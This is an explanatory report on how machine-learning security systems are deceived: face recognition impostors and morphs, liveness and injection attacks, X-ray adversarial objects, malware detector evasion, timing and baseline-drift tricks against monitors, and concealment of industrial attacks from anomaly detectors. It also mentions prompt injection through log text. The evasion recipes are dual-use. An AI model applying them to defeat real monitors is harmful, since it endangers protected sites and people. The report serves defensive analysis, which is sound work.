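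Certified defences are guaranteed to work against any patch within stated limits, even one designed with full knowledge of the defence. A certified masking defence covers one part of the image at a time and runs the detector on each masked copy. If the patch is small enough, at least one mask hides it while leaving enough of the person to detect.

Zheng and colleagues tested two certified defences with YOLOv3. Against a single patch, ObjectSeeker raised average precision from 32 to 69, and DetectorGuard achieved about the same. The best uncertified defences scored about 87. These scores come from one attack, so they don't measure how many people the guarantee covers. The computation ObjectSeeker needs also grows exponentially with the number of patches. Neither guarantee applies to clothing that covers most of the body, because no mask can hide the pattern and leave the person visible.

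### Sensors based on different physics

A printed pattern has no obvious effect on a buried cable that detects footsteps or a microwave sensor that detects moving bodies. Combining such sensors with cameras therefore protects even against patterns not yet invented, which none of the software defences can guarantee. A thermal camera is a less independent check than it might seem, because Long and colleagues' shirt deceived both thermal and visible-light cameras with the same area of cloth.

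The benefit depends on how the site combines the signals. Suppose a camera detects an intruder in patterned clothing only 10% of the time, and a buried cable independently detects the same intruder 90% of the time. If either can raise the alarm, the site senses 1 − 0.9 × 0.1, or 91%, of such intruders. If both must agree, it senses only 9%, so defeating the camera is almost enough to defeat the combined system. Letting either sensor raise the alarm costs more in equipment and passes on the nuisance alarms of both. Systems such as Sandia's Deliberate Motion Analytics aim to reduce these nuisance alarms by fusing the signals. None of the attack studies discussed here tested a camera together with a buried cable or a microwave sensor, so the gain in practice remains unmeasured.

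## Deceiving identity checks and baggage screening

A fence camera only has to detect a person, but a face recognition system at a door has to identify them. An attacker at the door usually wants to be identified as someone else.

### How a face becomes a match

A face recognition model turns a photograph into a vector, typically a list of a few hundred numbers. The model is trained to produce vectors that point in similar directions for photographs of the same person. At an identity check, the software compares the new photograph's vector with one stored at enrolment and calculates a similarity score. This is often the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

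Suppose each vector had only two numbers. An employee's stored vector is (1, 0), and today's photograph gives (0.96, 0.28), so the score is 0.96. A colleague whose vector is (0.5, 0.87) scores 0.5 against the same record. With a threshold of 0.8, the door opens for the employee and stays locked for the colleague. A higher threshold keeps out more strangers but also rejects more employees who have aged or are standing in poor light.

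The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that reach the threshold. In one-to-one verification, a person presents a badge or types a number, and the software makes a single comparison with that employee's record. In one-to-many identification, the person just looks at the camera, and the software searches the whole list. Each record on the list gives a stranger another chance. If the false match rate is 1 in 100,000, the site has enrolled 5,000 people, and the comparisons are independent:

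P(some false match) = 1 − (1 − 0.00001)⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

| People enrolled | Chance that a stranger matches someone |
|---|---|
| 1 (a one-to-one check) | 0.001% |
| 100 | 0.1% |
| 5,000 | 4.9% |
| 50,000 | 39% |

For one-to-many searches, NIST reports the false positive identification rate, which is how often a search for someone not on the list returns a match. To bring that rate down to 1 in 100,000 with 5,000 people on the list, the site would need a false match rate of 1 in 500 million for each comparison. With that stricter threshold, it would turn away more of its own staff.

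### Impostors who choose their target

These figures describe strangers who match by accident, but an attacker can look for an employee they resemble. In 2025 the US Department of Homeland Security's Remote Identity Validation Rally (RIVR) tested how well products match a selfie to the photograph on an identity document. It covered 16 vendors and 1,632 volunteers, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. According to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*, impostors from the same demographic group as their victim caused 11 times as many false matches on the median system. Only seven of the 16 systems had an acceptable false match rate against such impostors.

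Shufti, one of the best performers, published its own counts of false matches: 146 in about 7.9 million comparisons overall (roughly 1 in 54,000), and 50 in about 250,000 comparisons between demographically similar people (roughly 1 in 5,000). If the second rate applied to a one-to-many search, and 1,000 of a site's employees were demographically similar to the intruder, their records alone would give an 18% chance of a false match.

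Even this assumes that the attacker does not prepare. Suppose a group of 20 people has photographs of all 5,000 employees and a copy of a similar face matcher. They can make 100,000 comparisons in private, so at a false match rate of 1 in 100,000 they should expect one match and have a 63% chance of at least one. The person who matches then needs only that employee's badge. A one-to-one check is still much better than a search, which the same person could pass without a badge.

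An attacker can also alter the face itself. Researchers have optimised patterns for spectacle frames in much the same way as the clothing patterns that defeat person detectors. A wearer who wants to avoid recognition needs a pattern that moves their vector away from their own record, in almost any direction. Impersonating an employee is harder because the pattern has to move the vector close to one particular record. *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (Nguyen, Fernando and colleagues, 2023) describes such glasses alongside cruder devices, including a printed mask of an artist's face that sold for $200.

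Avoiding recognition helps an attacker where software is used to spot banned visitors or to check whether an applicant has already enrolled under another name, but not at a door that stays locked by default.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding recognition | Control of their own appearance | A door locked by default, or a guard who asks people to uncover their faces |
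| Impersonation with the attacker's own face | A resemblance to an employee, or an accessory that fools the model | A badge and PIN, or a stricter threshold |
| Mask, photograph or screen | Pictures of the employee and time at the reader | A liveness check, or a guard who can see the reader |
| Video inserted behind the camera | Access to the cable, device or network, or enrolment through the attacker's own phone | Sealed cameras that authenticate their video, or software that detects insertion |
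| Photograph that blends two faces | An accomplice the site will enrol, and a chance to supply the photograph | Staff who take the photograph themselves |

*Autonomous System Subversion Tactics* (Spirito, Gomez et al., 2022), another Idaho National Laboratory report, includes an attack on multi-factor access control among its six scenarios for advanced reactors. Someone with access to the model or its database could also, for example, add a backdoor that makes the model accept anyone wearing a trigger, or reconstruct employees' faces from stored vectors.

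### Masks, photographs and screens

The ISO/IEC 30107 standards use the term presentation attack for showing the sensor an artefact or an altered face to get around the system's rules. A liveness check, or presentation attack detection, is meant to detect whether a real, undisguised person is in front of the camera. A passive check only analyses the picture, while an active one requires the person to do something, such as blink or turn their head.

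Part 3 of the standard, ISO/IEC 30107-3, defines the two main error rates:

- APCER, the attack presentation classification error rate, is the share of attacks that the check accepts as genuine.
- BPCER, the bona fide presentation classification error rate, is the share of genuine presentations that it rejects as attacks.

APCER is 3% if six of 200 masks get through, and BPCER is 2% if the check stops 20 of 1,000 employees. Testers calculate APCER separately for each type of attack because an average can hide a serious weakness. For example, a product that stops all 900 photographs but only 50 of 100 masks misses 5% of attacks on average, even though half the masks get through.

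Neither rate accounts for the face match. A silicone mask may pass the liveness check but not resemble the employee. The standard has a separate measure for complete systems, the impostor attack presentation accept rate, which counts only attacks that pass both checks. This figure is more useful for access control, but a vendor who sells only the liveness check can't supply it.

NIST's main public evaluation, *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023), tested 82 passive algorithms from 45 developers on about 20,000 attack attempts and 21,000 genuine presentations. NIST described only the types of attack that several developers detected well and withheld the rest. The table gives the best result by any algorithm on still images of impersonation attacks.

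| Attack | Attacks missed when the check rejects 1% of genuine users | Genuine users rejected when it misses 1% of attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph or screen, edges and hands visible | 0% | 0.01% |
| The same, with edges and hands out of view | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 0% | 0.03% |
| Undisclosed type 1 | 7% | 6.9% |
| Undisclosed type 4 | 13% | 20% |
| Undisclosed type 7 | 1.2% | 1.2% |

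No single algorithm achieved all these results. The zero for silicone masks comes from only 207 images, so the true miss rate could be as high as about 1.4% even if every image were independent. Attacks meant to conceal an identity were harder to detect than impersonation. With 1% of genuine users rejected, the best algorithm for detecting concealment missed 62% of type 4 attacks. Adding the scores of four good algorithms beat the best single one in every impersonation category, which suggests that different products miss different attacks.

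Ngan and colleagues used stored pictures and publicly documented attacks, and did not test active checks or special hardware such as near-infrared lighting. RIVR later tested both active and passive systems. *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* (Biometric Update, March 2026) reports that only one of 12 passive systems met the required APCER. That system, from Paravision, missed 1.7% of attacks and rejected fewer than 0.5% of genuine users. Three of the six active systems met the requirement. One of them missed no attacks but rejected about 6% of genuine users. Another, from Idemia Public Security, missed 3.3% of attacks, rejected 4.8% of genuine users and took 23 seconds per transaction.

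RIVR simulated people proving their identity remotely by phone, so a fixed reader could do better or worse, but the results still give an idea of the practical effects of errors. At a gate with 2,000 entries a day, a 6% BPCER means 120 false rejections a day, and guards who deal with that many may start waving people through. If an attacker had an independent 1.7% chance of passing the liveness check on each attempt, ten attempts would give them a 16% chance of passing at least once. A reader that locks and calls a guard after two or three failures removes most of the advantage of repeated attempts.

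### Video inserted behind the camera

In an injection attack, the attacker bypasses the lens and feeds a recording or a synthetic face directly into the software. This appeals to attackers because, according to slides from a 2025 conference at NIST, a fake video stream loses little or no image quality and avoids the checks that look for a screen. On a phone or laptop, a program that imitates a camera can supply the stream. At a turnstile, the attacker would have to reach the camera's cable, the reader's electronics or the network behind it, which requires an insider or a break-in.

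A protected site is therefore most exposed when it enrols people remotely. If contractors can register their faces from home, an attacker controls the whole device and may obtain a valid-looking record by submitting a synthetic face. Requiring people to enrol in person, at the site's own camera, removes this route without having to detect deepfakes.

NIST left injection out of its 2023 evaluation, and ISO/IEC 30107 does not cover it. A newer European specification, CEN/TS 18099, *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024), sets out how to build and test detectors for it. Laboratories grade attacks by the time and expertise they need. Imitation webcams and phone emulators belong to the middle level, according to Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (June 2026).

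Tests so far have produced very good results. The laboratory BixeLab tested an Oz Forensics product between May and August 2025, and Oz Forensics reported that the product blocked every injection and rejected no genuine users, according to Biometric Update's *BixeLab test shows Oz Forensics' biometric IAD protects against deepfake fraud*. SecurityBrief Asia reports that Ingenium, another laboratory, spent 40 days on an iProov product without finding a working injection method. That product rejected 1.3% of genuine users, according to Biometric Update's *iProov becomes first vendor to achieve Ingenium Level 4*.

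Each of these tests examined one vendor's product, and vendors have little reason to publicise a failure. Public comparisons have tested many products against the same masks and photographs, but there seems to be no equivalent for injected videos. The results are good evidence that a well-designed product can resist the methods a laboratory tries, but weak evidence of how the typical product performs.

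### Photographs that blend two faces

A morph is a photograph that blends two or more faces. In the two-number example, the employee's vector (1, 0) and the colleague's vector (0.5, 0.87) scored only 0.5 against each other. A blend of their faces might produce a vector halfway between them, (0.87, 0.5), which scores 0.87 with each. If the site stores the blended photograph, the door opens for both people. In real systems, strangers' vectors are often close to perpendicular, but a vector halfway between two perpendicular ones still scores 0.71 with each, which may well exceed the threshold.

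This helps explain why better face recognition has not solved the problem. Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection* reported in May 2026 that Ngan had presented results for five leading developers. Over seven years, their algorithms had become much better at recognising genuine users but little or no better at resisting morphs. NIST's *FATE MORPH* defines vulnerability to morphs as the share that match both contributors when the threshold is set to a false match rate of 1 in 10,000.

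A morphing attack requires an accomplice whom the site will approve. That person passes the background check, supplies a photograph that blends both faces, and hands over the badge and PIN, so the extra factors that stop a lookalike give no protection. A guard may not catch the attacker either. Ngan and Grother (2025), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B*, expect a border officer to see the resemblance and let the traveller pass, especially if the two people in the morph are of the same sex and similar in age and race. Nobody knows how common morphs are, and the known cases were found during ordinary border and immigration work.

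Automated morph detectors are of two kinds. A single-image detector looks for traces of blending, such as odd textures around the eyes and nostrils. It can work well on morphs made with the same software as those it was trained on, but is often very poor on others, and printing and rescanning a photograph can remove the traces. A differential detector compares the suspect photograph with a trusted one of the person presenting it, and its accuracy is more consistent across morphing methods. One of the best in NIST's evaluation catches about 72% of morphs while wrongly flagging 1% of genuine photographs.

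At a site that receives 3,000 badge photographs a year, two of them morphs, such a detector would flag about 30 innocent people and, on average, 1.4 of the morphs. Someone with time to investigate could manage that workload, but a flag alone is weak evidence. Ngan and Grother suggest looking for scars, moles or ear shapes that appear in only one of the photographs, reading the image file's metadata, and checking a fingerprint or iris. They also suggest searching the existing photographs, since a morph may match two different people, with scores that are unusually low for a genuine match.

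Prevention is simpler, because nobody can submit a morph if a trained member of staff takes every badge photograph. But a site that verifies newcomers by their passports is still vulnerable if the passport office accepted a morph. An intruder whose face was blended with an accomplice's could present the accomplice's genuine passport, pass as the accomplice, and get a badge with the intruder's photograph and the accomplice's name. An earlier photograph from a trusted source, or a fingerprint taken during vetting, could expose the switch.

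### Objects that confuse X-ray detectors

Baggage scanners at an entrance look for weapons, tools and explosives, and detection software draws boxes around suspicious shapes for the screener. A printed patch is useless against it because X-rays pass through ink almost unchanged. The intensity that reaches the sensor is:

I = I₀ · exp(−μx)

Here I₀ is the intensity of the beam, x is the thickness of the object, and μ depends on its density and atomic composition. With invented but reasonable values, 3 millimetres of metal with μ = 4 per centimetre lets through 30% of the beam. Two such pieces overlapping let through only 9%, because their transmissions multiply. A layer of ink 0.02 millimetres thick with μ = 0.2 per centimetre lets through 99.96%. An attacker therefore has to work with shape, material and position.

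Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) describe *X-Adv* as the first study of physical adversarial attacks on X-ray detection. They wrote a program that converts a three-dimensional shape into its X-ray image and lets gradients flow back through the conversion, so they could adjust the shape step by step to mislead a detector they had full access to. A second program searched for the place in the luggage where the object would disrupt detection most. The researchers then printed the objects in metal and reported a successful attack on a commercial X-ray inspection system.

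The objects took up only 1.78% of the image and did not cover the prohibited item, although other things in the luggage could cover it. The older method of hiding an item behind a thick metal plate gives a screener a reason to open the bag.

These experiments are limited evidence of what would happen at a real entrance. Liu and colleagues mainly studied untargeted attacks, in which any wrong label counts as a success. If the software labels a knife as scissors, the screener still sees a box around it and will probably search the bag. Making the detector treat the item as background is more dangerous, but they describe it as harder. The attacker also needs to know the target detector or rely on an attack transferring from another model. An object designed for one flat projection may fail if the bag lies differently or the scanner takes a second view.

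No later public experiment with physical objects of this kind appears to exist, so the 2023 work remains the main evidence. Other recent research deals with ordinary detection accuracy. *Illicit object detection in X-ray imaging using deep learning techniques* (2025) compares deep-learning detectors and cites several works on finding prohibited items that other objects partly cover. A smuggler who can hide a tool with everyday objects has little need of an optimised metal shape. The test images in *STING-BEE* (2025), which introduces a vision-language model for baggage scans, include, for example, pliers behind a box of computer chips and pliers disguised as an ornament with a chain.

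### What a human screener adds

An X-Adv object does not cover the prohibited item, so a screener who examines the X-ray image carefully may still see the item unless other luggage hides it. The screener may also wonder about the odd piece of metal nearby. Screening loses this safeguard if the software clears bags automatically and the screener sees only those it flags.

Even a screener who sees every bag may rely on the software. In a hypothetical example, a screener working alone finds 80% of prohibited items. With software that marks 90% of them, the screener confirms 95% of the marked items but finds only 60% of the unmarked ones, because the screener has come to trust the software. Overall detection rises to 91.5%. If an attacker then uses an object that reduces the share of prohibited items the software marks to 10%, overall detection falls to 63.5%, below the 80% the screener finds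 alone.

That effect will vary in size between sites, and the experiments with adversarial objects did not measure it. Laboratory studies of visual search have long found that people miss targets more often when targets are rare, and weapons in bags are very rare at most protected sites. Many scanners can counter this by inserting pictures of prohibited items into real scans, which keeps screeners alert and measures how many items they find. A site could use the same feature to measure how much screeners rely on the software, by inserting some items without a box and comparing the share found with that of screeners who work unaided. It could also have screeners examine each image before the boxes appear, but this would slow the queue.

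## Deceiving systems that monitor networks, staff and industrial processes

The attacks described so far change how a jacket, a face or a suitcase looks, and the attacker can use almost any pattern or shape that is practical to make. Attackers have less freedom against software that monitors computers and machinery, because whatever they alter has to keep working. A malicious program must still run. A network message must follow its protocol, the agreed format and order of messages, or the receiving machine will reject it. A false pressure reading must be physically plausible and agree with the temperature and flow readings that the attacker cannot change.

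The size of the change matters less for programs than for images. People don't normally look at a program's individual bytes, so an attacker can alter thousands of them without making it look stranger. In the evasion formula, a requirement that the change preserve the program's function replaces the limit on the size of δ.

Suppose a malware detector uses two measurements between 0 and 1: how heavily a program uses encryption, and how much ordinary text its file contains. It multiplies the first by 3, subtracts twice the second, and raises an alarm if the result is above 1. A program that encrypts a victim's files for ransom measures 0.8 and 0.2, so it scores 3(0.8) − 2(0.2) = 2. The attacker can't reduce the encryption without stopping the program from working, but can add text to the file until the second measurement reaches 0.75. The score is then 3(0.8) − 2(0.75) = 0.9, and the detector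 raises no alarm.

*Tarallo* (2025) presents an attack on detectors that analyse a program's behaviour as it runs. It criticises earlier studies that altered only the measurements of this behaviour, which can result in combinations that no working program could produce, and counted these as evasion. The success rates from such studies are therefore likely to be too high.

### Malware detection

The best-known attack on a commercial product worked much like the example. In July 2019 two researchers at the Australian company Skylight Cyber analysed Cylance PROTECT, an antivirus product based on a neural network. They found that the model was strongly biased in favour of one computer game, and that they could disguise a malicious file by adding a list of text strings to the end of it. According to TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, the method worked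 on all ten of the most common malware samples of May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger set of 384.

Cylance reported a lower success rate of 50% from its own tests. Either way, an attacker needed little skill, according to the CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), an advisory sponsored by the US government. Cylance released a patch within three days. The patch removed the features that were easiest to tamper with, added checks for tampering, and adjusted the model so that a few features could not dominate the score. The CERT Coordination Center expected that attackers could still use the remaining features to evade the model, and advised customers to add other layers of detection. The patch installed automatically only on computers that connected to Cylance's services, so a plant with offline machines would have had to install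 it another way.

A more recent case involved Gmail, where scanning every attachment with every tool would be too slow. Google first identifies each file's type, then sends it to a specialised scanner. One program that identifies the type is Magika, a neural network that reads only 1,536 bytes from the beginning, middle and end of a file. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) attacked Magika instead of the scanners. If Magika mistakes a PDF for another kind of file, the PDF goes to a scanner not designed to find malicious PDFs.

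Google had published Magika, the model that Gmail was using, so the researchers could carry out a white-box attack. Without keeping the files usable, they could make Magika misclassify 90% of them by changing five bytes. Keeping the files valid gave the model little extra protection, since the researchers needed only 13 changes to reach 90% in each of seven common formats when they altered only bytes that a program ignores, such as comments.

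The evidence that the attack defeats Gmail as a whole is weaker. The researchers tested one malicious PDF, chosen because popular antivirus scanners did not detect it. They also had to remove the file's extension, since Gmail sends anything ending in ".pdf" to the PDF scanner regardless of Magika's output. Gmail delivered the altered file. A scanning station for USB drives that sorts files by type could have a similar weakness, and a simple rule based on the extension could block the same attack.

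Nasr and colleagues also tested several defences. Replacing the public model with a retrained copy reduced the success rate of ten-byte attacks from 90% to 35%, but an attacker could regain most of the lost success by training many substitute models. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97% when it targeted ten-byte changes, and to below 90% when it targeted 15-byte changes. Scrambling the file's bytes with a secret key before the model processes them worked better. Even a well-resourced attacker who changed 50 bytes then succeeded only 20% of the time. Google has since added this defence to Gmail. It does not protect against an attacker who obtains the key and the private model.

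Commercial antivirus products have resisted altered malware fairly well, though unevenly. *PhantomCall* (2026) reports a test of 5,029 Windows programs altered to deceive two research detectors. Three commercial products, installed that April, each missed 14% to 18% of them. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) used VirusTotal, a service that then ran 70 antivirus engines. Most of the ten leading products resisted the altered files well, but some other engines missed many of them.

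Attackers do much better when they can practise on the target. In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) trained a program by trial and error to alter Android malware, using only the target's verdicts as feedback. The altered malware evaded seven detectors 78.8% of the time on average. The result isn't directly comparable with the Windows tests, but anyone who buys a site's antivirus product can practise on it. Even a 15% success rate is useful to such an attacker, because the chance that at least one of ten independent variants gets through is about 80% (1 − 0.85¹⁰), and the attacker can test them privately to find out which one to send. The program can also help defenders, since detectors trained on its altered malware resisted a wider range of attacks than those trained with earlier methods.

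### Network traffic and the timing of messages

Intrusion detectors on industrial networks often divide traffic into short time windows and calculate statistics for each, such as the number of messages. An attacker can therefore change the detector's input without changing any message.

Suppose the detector raises an alarm when it counts nine or more messages in a one-second window. An attacker's program sends ten messages just before a window ends, which sets off the alarm. If the program delays the last three by a few hundredths of a second, they fall into the next window. The detector then counts seven messages in the first window and three in the second, so it raises no alarm, even though the same ten messages arrived in the same order.

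*Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi, 2026) describes an attack of this kind that keeps each delay within the normal variation of the traffic and never queries the detector. The attacker must control a device that sends the traffic and estimate the length of the windows. The researchers tested the attack with three kinds of model on two public collections of industrial traffic. Detection became worse for attacks that sent enough packets to spread across windows, but hardly changed for others. A rival method that repeatedly queried the detector succeeded more often, but those queries might attract attention on a guarded network, so the attack that avoids them may be more practical.

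Some organisations also have language models read their security logs, which exposes the models to prompt injection through the text of a log entry.

### Staff monitoring and moving baselines

Insiders are allowed to use the system, so they don't need to disguise a program or a message. Software for detecting them compares each employee's activity with a profile of that person's normal behaviour. *Artificial Intelligence for Digital Security and Protections* (Sample and Eggers, 2020), a report from Idaho National Laboratory, describes the use of such software at nuclear sites and notes that it often produces many false alarms because people's behaviour varies so much.

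One way to reduce false alarms is to keep updating the profile as the employee's work changes. But this also allows a patient insider to change what counts as normal. Suppose the software's baseline for an engineer is 20 restricted files a day, and it raises an alarm when the day's count is more than 10 above the baseline. Each evening it calculates a new baseline:

new baseline = 0.9 × old baseline + 0.1 × today's count

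A sudden jump to 60 files would set off the alarm, so the engineer opens 30 on the first day, just within the limit. The baseline rises to 0.9(20) + 0.1(30) = 21, so the engineer can open 31 the next day, then 32, and so on. On the 31st working day, the engineer opens 60 files without setting off the alarm. By the end of that day, the engineer has opened 775 more files than usual.

Loosening the alarm to reduce false positives speeds this up. If the software allows 20 files above the baseline instead of 10, the engineer reaches 60 on the 11th day. A percentage limit is also risky, because the permitted increase grows with the baseline. With a limit of 50% above the baseline, the permitted count rises 5% a day and doubles in about three weeks.

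A frozen baseline would catch the slow increase on the second day, when the count reaches 31. It would also raise an alarm whenever an employee changed jobs or the plant shut down for maintenance, and it would treat an insider as normal if they were already taking files when the software set the baseline. A compromise is to add a second baseline that changes more slowly. If it gives each new day a weight of 1% and allows 20 files above the average, it flags the engineer on the 13th day. An engineer who knew about both baselines could still reach 60 files a day, but would need more than 100 working days. Comparing the engineer with colleagues in the same job would make this harder still, unless the colleagues were also involved or few people did the same work.

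No public experiment seems to have measured this attack on real staff monitoring. The closest evidence comes from industrial equipment. *Attack Pattern Mining to Discover Hidden Threats to Industrial Control Systems* (2025) describes an earlier study in which researchers gradually altered the data used to train a detector so that it would later miss attacks. The results may not carry over to staff monitoring, because colleagues and managers may notice a change in an employee's behaviour.

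### Hiding an attack on an industrial process

In an industrial plant, programmable logic controllers read sensors and operate pumps and valves. They send their readings to a central supervisory system, where operators and monitoring software can follow the process. An attacker who makes a pump run too fast normally leaves signs in those readings. To hide them, the attacker must also send false readings, as the Stuxnet malware did while it changed the speed of Iranian centrifuges.

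A common kind of detector uses an autoencoder, a neural network trained to reproduce its input. Engineers train it on readings from normal operation, so it reproduces normal readings accurately and unusual ones less well. For n sensors with readings rᵢ and reconstructed values vᵢ, the reconstruction error is:

error = (1/n) Σ(rᵢ − vᵢ)²

The alarm sounds if the error, often averaged over several time steps, exceeds a threshold. One published detector sets this threshold at the 99.5th percentile of the errors on its training data.

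Suppose an attacker is overfilling a tank. On a scale from 0 to 1, the pump's flow, the pipe's pressure and the tank's level all read 0.9, and the autoencoder reconstructs them as 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7. The mean squared error is (0.01 + 0.01 + 0.04)/3 = 0.02. If the threshold is 0.01, the alarm sounds.

Now suppose the attacker can change only the level reading and, for simplicity, that the reconstruction stays the same. Replaying yesterday's level of 0.4 raises the error to 0.037, because a low level does not fit strong flow and high pressure. Reporting 0.7 reduces the error to 0.007, and the alarm stays silent while the tank continues to fill.

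Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, tested this idea on two sets of data. BATADAL comes from a simulated water network with 43 variables, and WADI from a real water distribution testbed in Singapore, with readings from 82 sensors. They compared three ways to choose false readings:

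- Replay: send readings recorded at the same time on an earlier day.
- White-box search: use full knowledge of the detector to adjust the readings with the largest errors until the alarm stops.
- Black-box model: train a separate autoencoder on intercepted normal readings, then use it to make abnormal readings look normal.

The table shows recall, the share of time steps during an attack that the detector flagged.

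| Readings the attacker could change | Method | BATADAL | WADI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| All | Replay | 0 | 0.07 |
| All | White-box search | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| All | Black-box model | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| Those from one controller | Replay | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Those from one controller | White-box search | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| Those from one controller | Black-box model | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Those from one controller, without seeing the rest | Black-box model | 0.39 | 0.45 |

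An attacker who controls every reading does not need machine learning, because replay works at least as well as any other method. Replay is unreliable when the attacker controls only some of the readings. On BATADAL, replaying selected variables caused more alarms than no concealment unless the attack covered at least 40 of the 43. On WADI, however, replaying just a few well-chosen readings reduced detection.

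The black-box method needs little preparation. On WADI, 16 hours of normal readings were enough to train a model that reduced the detector's recall to 0.24. The model then produced each set of false readings in about 5 milliseconds, well within the one second between samples. On BATADAL, the same false readings also worked against two detectors with different designs, so an attacker may not need to know which kind of detector a plant uses.

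Recall measures the share of attack time steps that a detector flags, not the chance that operators will notice an attack. A ten-minute attack on WADI lasts 600 time steps, so if the detector flagged 12% of them, operators would still have alarms for 72 seconds. As with missed camera frames, the chance of noticing depends on whether the misses are spread across all attacks or cover some attacks completely. Erba and colleagues counted whole attacks in a live test on the Singapore testbed, where they disrupted the equipment five times, for between 1 and 22 minutes. The detector caught four of the five disruptions without concealment and none with it. The attacker in those trials could change every reading, so the results don't show how well one compromised controller would hide a disruption.

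Later researchers have extended the work to other detectors. According to *Attack Pattern Mining to Discover Hidden Threats to Industrial Control Systems*, some used gradients to evade recurrent neural networks on WADI and on SWaT, a water treatment testbed. Others created two false values for each sensor, one to mislead the controller and another to evade the detector.

### Tests with reactor equipment and simulators

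The water experiments do not show how well such detectors would work at a nuclear plant. Argonne National Laboratory, another US government laboratory, has a test facility called METL that circulates molten sodium, as some advanced reactors would, but contains no radioactive material. For *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Testbed for Nuclear Infrastructure*, Blakely, Li and colleagues (2025) recorded data from 214 of its sensors and settings for 30 days, then altered copies of the data to imitate cyber attacks. They tested four detection methods on 15 attack scenarios at five levels of severity, for a total of 300 experiments.

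They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a detector gives a higher score to a randomly chosen attacked sample than to a randomly chosen normal one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

| Method | What it looks for | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Change point detection | Sudden shifts in a sensor's statistics | 0.785 |
| LSTM, a neural network for sequences | Unusual patterns over time | 0.636 |
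| Dependency violation | Broken relationships between sensors | 0.621 |
| Autoencoder | High reconstruction error | 0.580 |

The simplest approach, which looks for sudden changes, did best, and the autoencoder did little better than guessing. Detection also varied widely with the kind of attack, with an AUC of 0.903 for scenarios that broke physical relationships, 0.643 for replayed readings and 0.592 for a gradual loss of precision. More severe attacks were not consistently easier to detect, and in two scenarios they were somewhat harder.

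Blakely and colleagues altered the plant's data according to fixed rules, without adjusting them to any detector, so none of these experiments attacked a detection model. The results show how often the methods miss an attacker who doesn't try to evade them. One who tailored the changes to the detector would probably escape detection more often.

AUC also doesn't show how many false alarms a detector would raise in use. The study set the autoencoder's threshold at the 85th percentile of its errors on normal training data. If new data behave the same way, 15% of normal samples will exceed it. At one sample every 30 seconds, that is about 430 false alarms a day.

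Idaho National Laboratory and the Georgia Institute of Technology studied a more ambitious use of machine learning, in which models help to control the reactor. In an earlier phase of the programme, Spirito and colleagues had made models misclassify reactor transients, which are temporary changes in operating conditions. In *Autonomous System Inference, Trojan, and Adversarial Reprogramming Attack and Defense*, Spirito and Lamb (2023) connected learned models to a real industrial controller and a simulated pressurised water reactor. One model detected malfunctions from 70 plant variables, a second classified a steam generator's state as steady or changing, and a third forecast the generator's readings. They built one version of the system with manual tuning and another with automated tuning.

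In the study's clearest attack on the models themselves, an insider with access during a shutdown altered the stored training data so that the recorded flow of feedwater into the steam generator was always at its maximum. After retraining, the malfunction detector and the classifier had hardly changed, but the forecasts were much worse. The table gives the mean absolute error of the forecasts on live data.

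| Version and conditions | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|
| Manual tuning, changing power | 0.20 | 5.02 |
| Automated tuning, steady power | 0.017 | 3.25 |
| Automated tuning, changing power | 0.014 | 7.18 |

How the control system might respond depends on whether the forecast is too low or too high. The manually tuned model forecast too little flow, which could lead the system to add too much water. The automated version forecast too much, by 210 kilograms per second during changes in power, which could let the steam generator run dry. The malfunction detector would not have raised an alarm in either case. But Spirito and Lamb expected conventional safety systems, such as relief valves and water injection, to compensate. They thought the most likely outcome was a shutdown followed by an investigation.

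The second attack falsified live data on their way from the industrial controller, without altering the models. The researchers could cause an unnecessary reactor shutdown by changing the reported position of a feedwater valve. This attack exploits trust in a sensor more than any weakness specific to machine learning, since a conventional control program that relied on the same reading could make the same mistake. Spirito and Lamb still ranked live data as the most urgent thing to protect, because the attack was easy and damaging.

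The report ranks direct attacks on the model files lower because these require specialist knowledge and retraining tends to overwrite the changes. Its discussion of backdoors and of reprogramming a model for another task is mostly hypothetical. The sample script for reprogramming adds only random noise to the inputs, not a change calculated to mislead the model.

### Checks outside the model

Reconstruction detectors learn only from normal operation, so adversarial training is difficult to apply to them. *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2025) instead alters recorded attacks on SWaT and uses them to train detectors that learn from labelled attacks. Those detectors still depend on future attacks resembling the recorded ones. Several other checks do not depend on a learned model.

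A physics-based check tests whether readings obey a known law. If 50 litres of water a second enter a tank and 30 leave, 12 cubic metres accumulate in ten minutes. In a tank with a floor area of 40 square metres, the level should rise by 30 centimetres. An attacker who reports an unchanged level must also falsify at least one flow reading to pass the check. The check misses false readings that agree with one another, which helps explain why replay was harder to detect in the Argonne test than readings that broke physical relationships.

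The check also has to tolerate sensor errors. If it ignores a mismatch of up to 5 litres a second, an attacker can hide 18 cubic metres an hour, enough to raise the tank's level by 3.6 metres over an eight-hour night. Adding up the mismatch over time would expose this, but a slightly miscalibrated flowmeter would eventually set off the same alarm.

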